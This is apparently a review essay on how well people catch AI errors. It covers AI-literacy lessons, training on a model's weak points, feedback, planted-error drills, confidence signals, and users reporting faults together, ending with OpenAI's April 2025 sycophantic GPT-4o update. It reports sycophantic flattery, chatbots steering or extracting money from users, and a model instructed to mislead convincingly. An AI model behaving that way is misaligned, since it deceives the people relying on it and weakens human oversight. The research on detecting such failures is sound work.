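A lesson can explain more than a banner can, such as why a chatbot sounds confident when it is wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short written lesson on 36 final-year secondary school students in Estonia. Everyone read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. About half then read several more pages, with pictures of real errors, on how it predicts the next word, how to write requests, what mistakes it makes and how to check its answers. The lesson took less than four minutes on average.

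The students then received eight mathematical puzzles intended for children about four years younger. Each came with an answer and explanation from ChatGPT, which was wrong on half of the puzzles. Students could use the answer or reject it and solve the puzzle themselves.

| What students read | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 44% | 19% | 0.7 |
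| Introduction and lesson | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |

The lesson group rejected slightly more wrong answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected nearly twice as many correct answers, and that difference was significant. If anything, they became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although d′, which measures this ability, is very imprecise with so few students and puzzles.

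The lesson could plausibly have created a general aversion to ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because such an aversion should also have reduced the number of wrong answers students accepted. But that number did fall slightly, and a sample of 36 is too small to rule out a much larger fall. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their figures, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13.

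The results also count against one of Ibrahim and colleagues' explanations for why warning labels fail, which is that a false sense of understanding makes people rely on AI more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for this, but the students who had the lesson relied on ChatGPT less.

Students could have spotted some of the errors without knowing anything about AI. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. Students who had taken the lesson said they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they spent no longer deciding whether to accept its answers. Across both groups, students who took longer over answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were wrong or correct, so extra time may have increased doubt more than accuracy.

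A lesson about AI doesn't teach people to do the task without it. Students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one in only 22 of those cases.

Other lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and another in which a short caution about an AI's performance on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. The caution was also more specific than a general list of weaknesses, because it specified when to expect errors.

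*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how pupils managed their use of AI in a science task. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 of the 116 pupils attended a two-hour workshop. It covered how models work, why they invent facts and flatter users, and habits such as adding context and asking follow-up questions. Pupils who attended were better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct, and 59% asked follow-up questions to improve an answer, compared with 28% of the others.

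This lesson was much longer than the Estonian one, and it taught pupils practical steps as well as facts about AI. Either difference could explain the better result, as could differences in age and task. Pupils' confidence about AI didn't predict how well they used it, so asking staff whether they feel better prepared is a poor way for an employer to judge a course.

### Knowing more and being harder to persuade

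A course may succeed for reasons that have little to do with what people report having learned. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate example answers and then choose between replies according to what a reward model prefers. The tutorial also shows how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

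The 274 participants either took this tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money from the participant for no charitable cause, and one helped choose a hotel while promoting certain "featured" options.

The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70, compared with the video, a fairly large difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. The odds of being persuaded were also 42% lower. Of the people who watched the video, 32.4% paid the chatbot that had no good cause, and a 42% reduction in the odds would bring this to about 22%. The 42% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction.

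Fan and colleagues found no link between how much literacy people gained and whether they resisted. Neither literacy scores nor trust in AI predicted whether a chatbot persuaded someone. The tutorial may have worked in a way the questionnaire didn't measure, for example by putting people on their guard just before the chatbot approached them. If so, its effect could fade within days. The experiment tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the resistance lasts.

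After the tutorial, fewer people agreed to give to the charity as well, so they weren't only resisting bad requests. The experiment was too small to give a reliable figure for each chatbot. Participants also knew they weren't spending real money, so they may have been more or less generous than they would be with their own.

People who had taken the tutorial later rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible than the others did. Fan and colleagues see this as a sign of better judgement, interpreting it as a more positive response to an ethical recommendation. But the chatbot was steering people towards featured hotels, most often with biased information, so the higher truthfulness rating could equally mean that they had failed to notice this. They chose the featured hotel somewhat less often despite rating the chatbot as more truthful, so here too resistance is weak evidence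 that people recognised what the chatbot was doing.

### Training for people at work

The larger 2023 experiment behind the study of BCG consultants who argued with GPT-4 gave an early sign that workplace training may backfire. On the same business problem, roughly 85% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 and only about 60% of those who also received an overview of how to use it effectively. Using GPT-4 effectively is a different skill from recognising when it is wrong, and the overview may have encouraged consultants to rely on it when they needed to doubt it.

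A Microsoft experiment at the clothing retailer Gap shows that studies of training can easily overlook this difference. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training for 388 employees using Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some learned its features and how to write basic requests, while others learned to treat it as a "thought partner" or smart intern and practised refining its answers in conversation. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company.

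An AI grader gave documents from the thought-partner group an average of 18.1 out of 20 and those from the other group 17.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an analysis the researchers chose after seeing the scores, 77.0% of the thought-partner group's documents got full marks, compared with 61.8% of the other group's. But many people never submitted a document, particularly in the thought-partner group. The apparent advantage disappears when everyone originally assigned is counted, since about 35% of the thought-partner group and 39% of the other group submitted a document that got full marks.

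One training group also met in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Earlier that day, the thought-partner group had followed a demanding procedure for working with Copilot in pairs. Only 71 of its 97 pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 pairs who worked as they liked, and its documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. Fatigue or frustration from this exercise may have carried over into the individual task.

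The experiment measured the quality of documents, not whether employees caught mistakes, so it can't show whether either kind of training makes people better checkers. It contained no planted errors, and a polished document with an invented figure could still have scored well. Human graders were much harsher than the AI grader, giving the individual documents an average of 11.8 out of 20. Encouraging staff to think of AI as an intern could even reduce checking, given what Wiles found about managers whose organisations list AI agents as staff, but Farach and colleagues didn't test this.

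The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did face planted errors. Their mistakes show that the training didn't fully protect them, but not whether it helped, because every physician in the trial had taken it. The trained physicians scored an estimated 62% when given flawed advice. If untrained physicians would have scored lower with the same advice, the training helped. If they would have scored the same, it made no difference, and if they would have scored higher, it did harm. To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to physicians who hadn't taken the course.

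## Which kinds of practice, feedback and checking aids improve detection?

Specific help has worked better than general lessons about AI, which leave users to work out for themselves which answers are wrong. In experiments, people made better decisions after practising on a model's known weak points, getting immediate feedback, experiencing an AI failure or seeing a signal attached to a particular answer. But few of these experiments counted false alarms as well as correct detections, so it is often unclear whether people became better at telling good output from bad or just more suspicious.

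### Lessons on a model's weak points

A model's errors often cluster in particular kinds of task. For example, an AI office assistant might handle most questions well but often get currency conversions wrong. Staff who knew this could check conversions closely and spend less time on other answers.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a four-step method for finding and teaching these patterns in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*.

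1. People do a task with and without the AI, which shows where they rely on it too much or too little.
2. A program represents each example as a list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar numbers. It then searches for groups of similar examples where people would do better if they relied on the AI more, or less.
3. A language model describes each group in words. The program finds examples that the description fits badly, and the language model uses them to revise it. One group of road photographs ended up as clear, uncongested highways at night.
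4. In each lesson, a user tries an example from one group and learns whether they and the AI were right. The user then reads the group's description, advice on whether to rely on the AI there, and how accurate people and the AI are on such examples. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on people judging whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with about 50 people in each group. People who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the AI without them. They also chose the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5%), so the lessons didn't simply make people suspicious of it. They spent about two seconds less on each photograph.

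The same kind of lesson did not improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as sociology and marketing. Participants saw an answer and a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5, and they were right 75.0% of the time without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

### Which patterns are worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on these questions. They began by defining two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

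coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose an office assistant answers 200 questions and gets 40 of them wrong. The table compares three invented patterns. The last two columns show the results if a user flagged every answer that fitted the pattern and no others. That user's catch rate would equal the coverage.

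| Pattern | Wrong answers | Right answers | Coverage | Error ratio | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about money | 25 | 75 | 62.5% | 0.33 | 47% | 0.4 |
| Currency conversions | 12 | 18 | 30% | 0.67 | 11% | 0.7 |
| Dates in leap years | 4 | 1 | 10% | 4 | 0.6% | 1.2 |

A narrow pattern picks out errors accurately but misses most of them, and broadening it to catch most errors turns it into little more than general suspicion.

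Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, and a user who learned it and applied it perfectly would catch only 11.2% of the model's errors. As models improve, the remaining errors may be harder to sum up in a few rules, and staff would need new lessons whenever the weak points changed. A lower threshold could still make sense where errors have serious consequences.

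The lessons failed even though the multiple-choice questions contained patterns worth teaching. One likely cause is that the program described them poorly. When Stringham and colleagues compared its descriptions with known patterns, the average match score never exceeded 3.25 out of 5. Giving GPT-4o a list of the wrong answers and asking what they had in common produced scores between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject.

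The earlier experiment may also have measured the wrong thing. Without AI, people answered 52.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the AI alone got 72.9%. Someone could predict that the AI would fail on a question and still not know the answer, so the lesson wouldn't raise their score. At work the prediction would still be useful, because the person could ask a colleague.

Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the original descriptions, and asked again. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting where the AI would fail. The average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

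This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions again. Participants could also answer that they were uncertain, and the lessons may have made them more willing to give a definite answer. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but after a pilot with six people, they trusted that only two had understood the task.

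The average also includes some large losses. Accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions they didn't fit. An employee who has learned that the assistant is bad at currency conversions might likewise distrust every calculation involving money.

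### Feedback after every answer

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people became much better at rejecting wrong answers when they got both pay and immediate feedback. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested feedback alone, but on a different kind of detection. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Roughly half learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others saw their results only at the end.

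People with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. Guessing would give 50%. Only the group with feedback improved as the experiment went on.

People couldn't have improved just by becoming more suspicious of every text, because each pair contained exactly one AI text. The standard formula for a choice between two options, d′ = √2 × z(share correct), gives a sensitivity of about 0.2 without feedback and 0.5 with it. Even with feedback, people were still poor at the task.

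Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, and those who felt very sure were usually right. Without feedback, participants made the most mistakes when they felt surest, doing worse than chance at that level of confidence. Some seemed to rely on a mistaken idea of how AI writes, such as expecting a stiff style, and nothing prompted them to drop it.

Learning to spot GPT-4o's style would not make a user better at finding a wrong total, because recognising who wrote a text is a different skill from recognising whether it is true. But the experiment shows that people can learn to detect features of AI output from feedback, without being told what to look for.

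Practice with feedback is hard to arrange at work because somebody has to know the right answer. One solution is to practise on old cases. The sales manager could ask the assistant to review forecasts from previous years, judge each review, and then check those judgements against what the company sold. The manager would get feedback in an afternoon instead of waiting a year for the outcome of a new forecast.

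### First-hand experience of failures

Long before chatbots, researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people get better at checking a machine's work after it has failed them. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and then suggested a diagnosis. They could check both against the system's readings, but had to click to see each reading.

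Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on this system for *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) and analysed results from 23. They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students found out.

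In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed one. Among students who had only read the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. By the aid's second miss, the first group had experienced a failure themselves and did almost as well as the second group (22% missed the fault, compared with 18%).

The benefit didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The reverse was also true in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the alarm was silent. By the same logic, an employee who has caught an AI inventing references may check references carefully and still accept its claim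 to have read every file.

Experiencing missed alarms also made students check more. They looked at about 19 readings a minute while the system seemed healthy, compared with 14 for the other students.

Two years later, in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same kind of system with 88 students to test the effect of experiencing a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had seen only correct ones. The students who had seen an early error had looked at slightly more of the relevant readings, but the experiment found no detectable increase in the time they took to check.

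More checking can't prevent every error. Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had looked at all the readings they needed to tell that it was wrong. Four of the five seemed not to have taken in what they saw, so a log of how many files or readings an employee opened is poor evidence that they noticed anything.

These error rates cover only occasions when the aid failed, so they don't show whether experienced students also rejected more correct advice. The simulated faults had clear answers, and the students had spent hours learning to find them without the aid, training that a manager reviewing a business plan doesn't have.

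The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias and that practice alone can't overcome complacency. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because experiencing a failure greatly reduced a particular error, but some students still made it.

### Planting errors in everyday work

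An organisation could create AI failures for its staff to experience instead of waiting for real ones. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose placing deliberate mistakes in the AI advice that people use at work and watching whether they notice. They compare these reliance drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send to test their employees.

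The organisers of a drill first choose a mistake that matters and that the employee would have avoided without AI. They then assess the risks, run the drill, repair any damage and debrief the staff. Someone who misses the mistake might get a simple warning the first time and a course if it happens again. If many people miss it, the organisation might change how it makes the decision or stop using AI for it.

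The mistakes can be produced quickly. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini a hidden instruction to mislead the user convincingly, and it confidently matched a heart sound to the wrong disease. Without the instruction, it usually got the answer right.

Supervision is harder because if the sales manager misses a planted error, somebody has to stop the forecast before it reaches the finance director. A hospital would need to avoid drills during emergencies, and some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for drills outside a training environment. Staff may also resent feeling that they could be tricked at any moment. Some might switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, and others might start rejecting good advice.

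The basic test can't detect that last problem unless the organisers also count how often staff reject unaltered output.

Drills might increase vigilance simply by making errors more common. In the earlier example of an office with ten faulty outputs in 1,000, checkers who flagged 1% of sound outputs caught about 12% of the faults. Suppose that drills make them readier to flag, so that they flag 5% of sound outputs. If they were no better at telling good outputs from bad, they would catch about 30% of the faults, or three instead of one, but their false alarms would rise from about 10 to 50. To improve on that trade-off, the drills would have to teach people what errors look like, so the debriefing is at least as important as the surprise.

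Hunter and colleagues make a proposal but don't test it. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command was much like a drill, but it measured how many people rejected the command, not whether repeated tests would make them better at rejecting such commands.

### Signals about a particular answer

Other methods add information to the screen rather than building the user's skills. The most common is to state the AI system's overall accuracy. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people about an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. They did better when they saw how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Their decisions improved even though they didn't report understanding the system any better.

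The traffic-light detector shows why the two kinds of information differ. Its overall accuracy was 78%, but it was correct on 90% of the photographs with more than five traffic lights and only 62% of those with one to four. A user who knows only the overall accuracy has no reason to check one photograph more carefully than another.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a signal on the kind of task where flawed advice had already worsened performance. The team behind the earlier trial in Pakistan had 72 physicians diagnose six written cases. The trial's registration required physicians to have at least ten hours of training in using a language model and planned a supervised session of about 75 minutes. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Three of the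 six recommendations contained serious planted errors.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of how likely each recommendation was to be right, with a coloured light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the confidence scores of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three scores were 100%.

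Reviewers scored each physician's diagnosis, the evidence for and against it and the proposed next steps without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered the average score by 14 points, so the 7.6-point gain is about half that loss, though the two trials used different models and physicians.

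The combined score doesn't show whether the signals helped physicians tell sound advice from flawed. Suppose physicians score 90% with sound advice, 62% with flawed advice and 80% with none. If half of the advice is flawed, they average 76% when they use all of it and would gain 4 points by ignoring it. If only 5% is flawed, they average 88.6% and would lose almost 9 points by ignoring it. A signal that merely made physicians more suspicious could therefore have looked helpful in this trial and done harm in an ordinary clinic. The light varied between cases, which should help physicians tell sound advice from flawed, but only separate scores for the two kinds of case could confirm that it did.

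The three models also did some of the detection that the physicians would otherwise have done. Models may spot errors inserted by researchers more easily than errors made by a model, because they may be prone to the same mistakes. The trial tested the overall accuracy figure and the coloured light together, but given the results Wang describes, the light probably had the larger effect.

### Highlighting possible errors

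A signal can also point to the exact words that need checking. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports the results of an early test by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture with people doing their normal kind of work. Accenture's business researchers wrote two summaries of company profiles, starting from text by ChatGPT. They had 70 hours and could consult any source.

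One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors marked in orange and a blue list of information that ChatGPT had been given but left out. A third group also saw purple highlighting on statements that matched the instructions or other sources.

| Display | Omissions detected | Extra time compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | None |
| Possible errors and omissions marked | 54% | No significant difference |
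| Probably correct text marked as well | 48% | 43% on one summary, 61% on the other |

On one summary, the plain-text group also missed 31% more errors than the groups with highlighting, and on the other it missed 10% more. These figures are relative, so if people with highlighting had missed 40 errors out of 100, those without it would have missed about 52 on the first summary and 44 on the second.

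Marking the text that was probably correct added a lot of time without helping people detect omissions. People using the better display, which listed missing information below the text, still missed nearly half of the omissions. Their finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's version, so many people seem to have edited the draft lightly instead of reconsidering it.

The highlighting was also better than an ordinary product might produce, because people helped prepare it. A real tool would miss some errors and mark some correct statements. The researchers left a few planted errors unhighlighted, but the article doesn't report those results separately, so we can't tell whether participants paid less attention to unmarked text. It also doesn't report how often participants deleted correct statements. As in the experiment Wang discusses, participants' own reports were a poor guide,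 since all three groups felt about equally aware of which errors to look for.

### Reasons for and against an answer

Many AI systems explain their answers, and users might hope to find mistakes by reading the explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high school graduates, using difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

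Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument in favour of the answer, or arguments on both sides. A different model wrote the arguments after the answer was fixed.

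| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Argument in favour | 42% | 26% | 0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Full reasoning text | 46% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 |

When people saw arguments both for and against an answer, they rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones than they did with no explanation. Seeing only an argument in favour mostly made them more likely to accept the answer, and they caught fewer errors than with no explanation.

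Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support "only". The full reasoning text did at least as well by d′, and overall accuracy was 60.4% with either format. The summary also improved both rates, though by less. The two-sided format stands out for its catch rate, so it is the better choice when missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

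All of these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point gain in the share caught has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The format may also be worse for people who think they already know the answer. Among people who said they did, accuracy was 80.0% with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. Those percentages come from a small share of the judgements, but a well-written objection could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct belief.

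The sales manager could try this without new software by asking the assistant for the best case for the 40% growth figure and the best case against it. The case against would include objections that an agreeable review leaves out. The manager would still have to judge which side was stronger and check the objections like any other claim, because the assistant might have invented them.

### Asking instead of telling

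Users can also reduce the number of faults they have to catch by asking questions instead of making statements. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), found that models were substantially more sycophantic when the user stated something than when the user asked about it. Sycophancy also increased with the certainty the user expressed, and it was stronger when the user wrote in the first person.

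The sales manager would therefore do better to write "Is 40% growth realistic for this company?" than "I'm convinced that we can grow by 40%." Users who forget can have the model reword their statements. Telling a model to turn statements into questions before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

Better phrasing can reduce the number of sycophantic answers that go undetected, but it does this by changing the model's answers, not by improving the user's ability to detect flattery. Suppose 20 of every 100 reviews are sycophantic and the manager misses 80% of them, which leaves 16 undetected. If better phrasing cut the number of sycophantic reviews to 10, only 8 would go undetected at the same 80% miss rate.

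### The methods compared

Only the comparison of explanations gives separate figures for catches and false alarms. In the table, "not separated" means the result combines the two, and "no figure" means there is no comparable measurement.

| Method | Evidence | Effect on catches | Effect on false alarms | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on weak points, photographs | Mozannar and colleagues | Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, not separated | Not separated | The lessons, then 2 seconds less per photograph |
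| Lessons on weak points, language questions | Mozannar and colleagues | No change in accuracy, not separated | Not separated | The lessons, then little change per question |
| Lessons on weak points, predicting failures | Stringham and colleagues | Better predictions, not separated | Not separated | Up to 75 minutes, including both tests |
| Immediate feedback, spotting AI text | Milička and colleagues | 65% correct with feedback, 55% without, not separated | Not separated | No figure |
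| Experience of missed alarms | Bahner and colleagues | First missed alarm caught by 82%, against 20% | No figure | About a third more checks |
| Experience of a wrong diagnosis | Reichenbach and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis rejected by 95%, against 80% | No figure | No significant difference |
| Reliance drills | Hunter and colleagues, a proposal | No figure | No figure | Preparation, supervision and debriefing, no figure |
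| AI's record on similar cases | Wang | Better decisions, not separated | Not separated | No figure |
| Accuracy figure and coloured light | 2026 physician trial | Score rose by 7.6 points, not separated | Not separated | No figure |
| Highlighting possible errors and omissions | MIT Sloan Management Review | Omissions caught rose from 17% to 54% | No figure | No significant difference |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | Rose from 46% to 53% | Fell from 40% to 32% | No figure |
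| Questions instead of statements | Dubois and colleagues | No figure, changes the model's answer | No figure | No figure |

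## Can many ordinary users together serve as a safety layer?

Most of these methods help one user at a time, and even the best miss many faults. But more than one person usually encounters the same fault in an AI system, and only one of them has to report it for the others to benefit. Distributed human oversight relies on this, with many ordinary users each seeing a small part of a system's behaviour and together reporting faults that its developers missed. It can work well for faults that recur and that at least some users recognise, but it does little about faults that nobody recognises or that do their damage the first time.

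### What numbers add

Suppose n users meet the same fault. Each notices it with probability q, and someone who notices it reports it with probability r. If the users act independently,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

In the debugging experiment, 7 of 24 students described the sycophantic chatbot's behaviour, so q is about 0.29. No good measurement of r seems to exist for AI faults at work, so 5% is an assumption. A single user then has a 1.45% chance of noticing and reporting the fault (0.29 × 0.05). With 100 users, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9855¹⁰⁰, or about 77%.

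| Users who meet the fault | If 1% of noticers report | If 5% report | If 20% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 100 | 25% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Because q and r are multiplied, doubling the share of users who notice a problem has the same effect as doubling the share of those users who report it. Noticing is hard to improve, so an employer may gain more by making reporting easier.

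The 29% is probably too high for ordinary work, where users seldom have a second chatbot to compare. The first report may also come late, since at these rates an average of 69 people must encounter the fault to produce one report (1 ÷ 0.0145). That delay is tolerable if the fault is a badly formatted table, but not if the assistant keeps steering buyers towards an overpriced supplier.

### Blind spots that users share

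The formula assumes that after one user misses a fault, the next user is still just as likely to notice it. Suppose instead that 29% of faults are obvious to everyone and the other 71% are invisible to everyone. The average q is still 0.29, but 100 users would report only about 29% of faults, and so would a million. Real faults don't divide this neatly, but whenever some are harder to notice than others, the true chance of a report is lower than the formula gives for the average q.

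A thirteenth rater with the same background would probably have missed the misplaced step in the meiosis video, as the other 12 did. People in one office often share training, deadlines and assumptions about the business. If the whole sales team believes that 40% growth is realistic, an agreeable assistant will confirm it to each of them, and none will have a reason to complain. One colleague from finance may be a better check on the assistant than ten extra salespeople.

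Personalised assistants also weaken the advantage of having many users. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how people interact with such tools. An assistant that remembers each user may behave a little differently with each. If a hundred people each met a different fault, the number of people who could notice any one fault might be closer to 1 than to 100.

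When an agent is about to delete a customer database, the only user who can refuse is the one supervising it, however many others use the same model. Reporting the deletion afterwards might protect other customers, but it wouldn't restore the database. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers rejected the dangerous command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If people and the check failed independently, using both would let through about 9.5% of such commands (0.11 × 0.864), compared with 11% for the check alone.

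### Nine real faults among 107 flags

More users also produce more false reports. Suppose that 2% of outputs are faulty and that users do as well as the EduPanel raters, who caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of sound scores. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 would be faulty, and users would flag about 9 of them, along with 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only about 8% of the flags would be correct (8.8 ÷ 106.8).

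If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, someone must spend nearly 18 hours to confirm nine faults, or about two hours per fault. That might be worthwhile for a hospital trying to find a wrong dose, but few offices would spend that long to find a clumsy sentence.

Having many users can help here too, provided that somebody groups their reports. Suppose 1,000 users encounter the same habit in a model, such as rounding growth figures up, and 5% of those who flag it send a report. With the same catch and false alarm rates, a faulty habit would attract about 22 reports and a harmless one about 5. A team that investigated only habits with at least 12 reports would look into about 99% of the faulty ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. If 2% of all habits were faulty, about 80% of those the team investigated would be faulty.

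This calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, but users can share dislikes as easily as blind spots. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first assistant lower than the ordinary one, so someone who simply counted complaints could choose the better assistant for repair.

Companies already run such a system for phishing emails, fake messages that try to steal passwords or money. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious emails. Staff reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, people kept reporting over long periods, and the workload was acceptable. Training built into the simulated attacks did not make employees more resistant, and may have made them more susceptible. But phishing is easier to handle than faulty AI output.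 A campaign often sends similar messages to many people, a specialist can usually confirm the fraud, and the company can then remove the message from other inboxes. An AI's flattering review of a manager's forecast reaches only that manager, and specialists may disagree about whether it was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of users encountering a sycophantic model began in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

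OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. The company ran the model on standard sets of questions and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. Those users seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

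The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the release began, and the full withdrawal was complete after about five.

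Users had also helped to cause the problem. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so training favoured the kinds of answers users had rated well. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

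Overall ratings can improve even as complaints increase, because a pleased majority can outnumber the minority who have noticed a problem. Suppose an update makes an assistant more flattering, and each 1,000 conversations bring 50 extra thumbs-up from people who enjoy the praise and 10 extra thumbs-down from people who find it false. The net rating rises by 40, and the company will learn about the false praise only if somebody reads the ten objections.

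The episode is good evidence that user feedback can help expose a fault that testing missed, but not that ordinary users are good at noticing sycophancy. OpenAI lists user feedback as only one signal and doesn't say how many people complained. If just one user in 100,000 had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints, while an office with 50 staff would probably have received none. Users could also compare the model with the version they had used a week earlier, which would not help them spot an assistant that had always been a little too agreeable.

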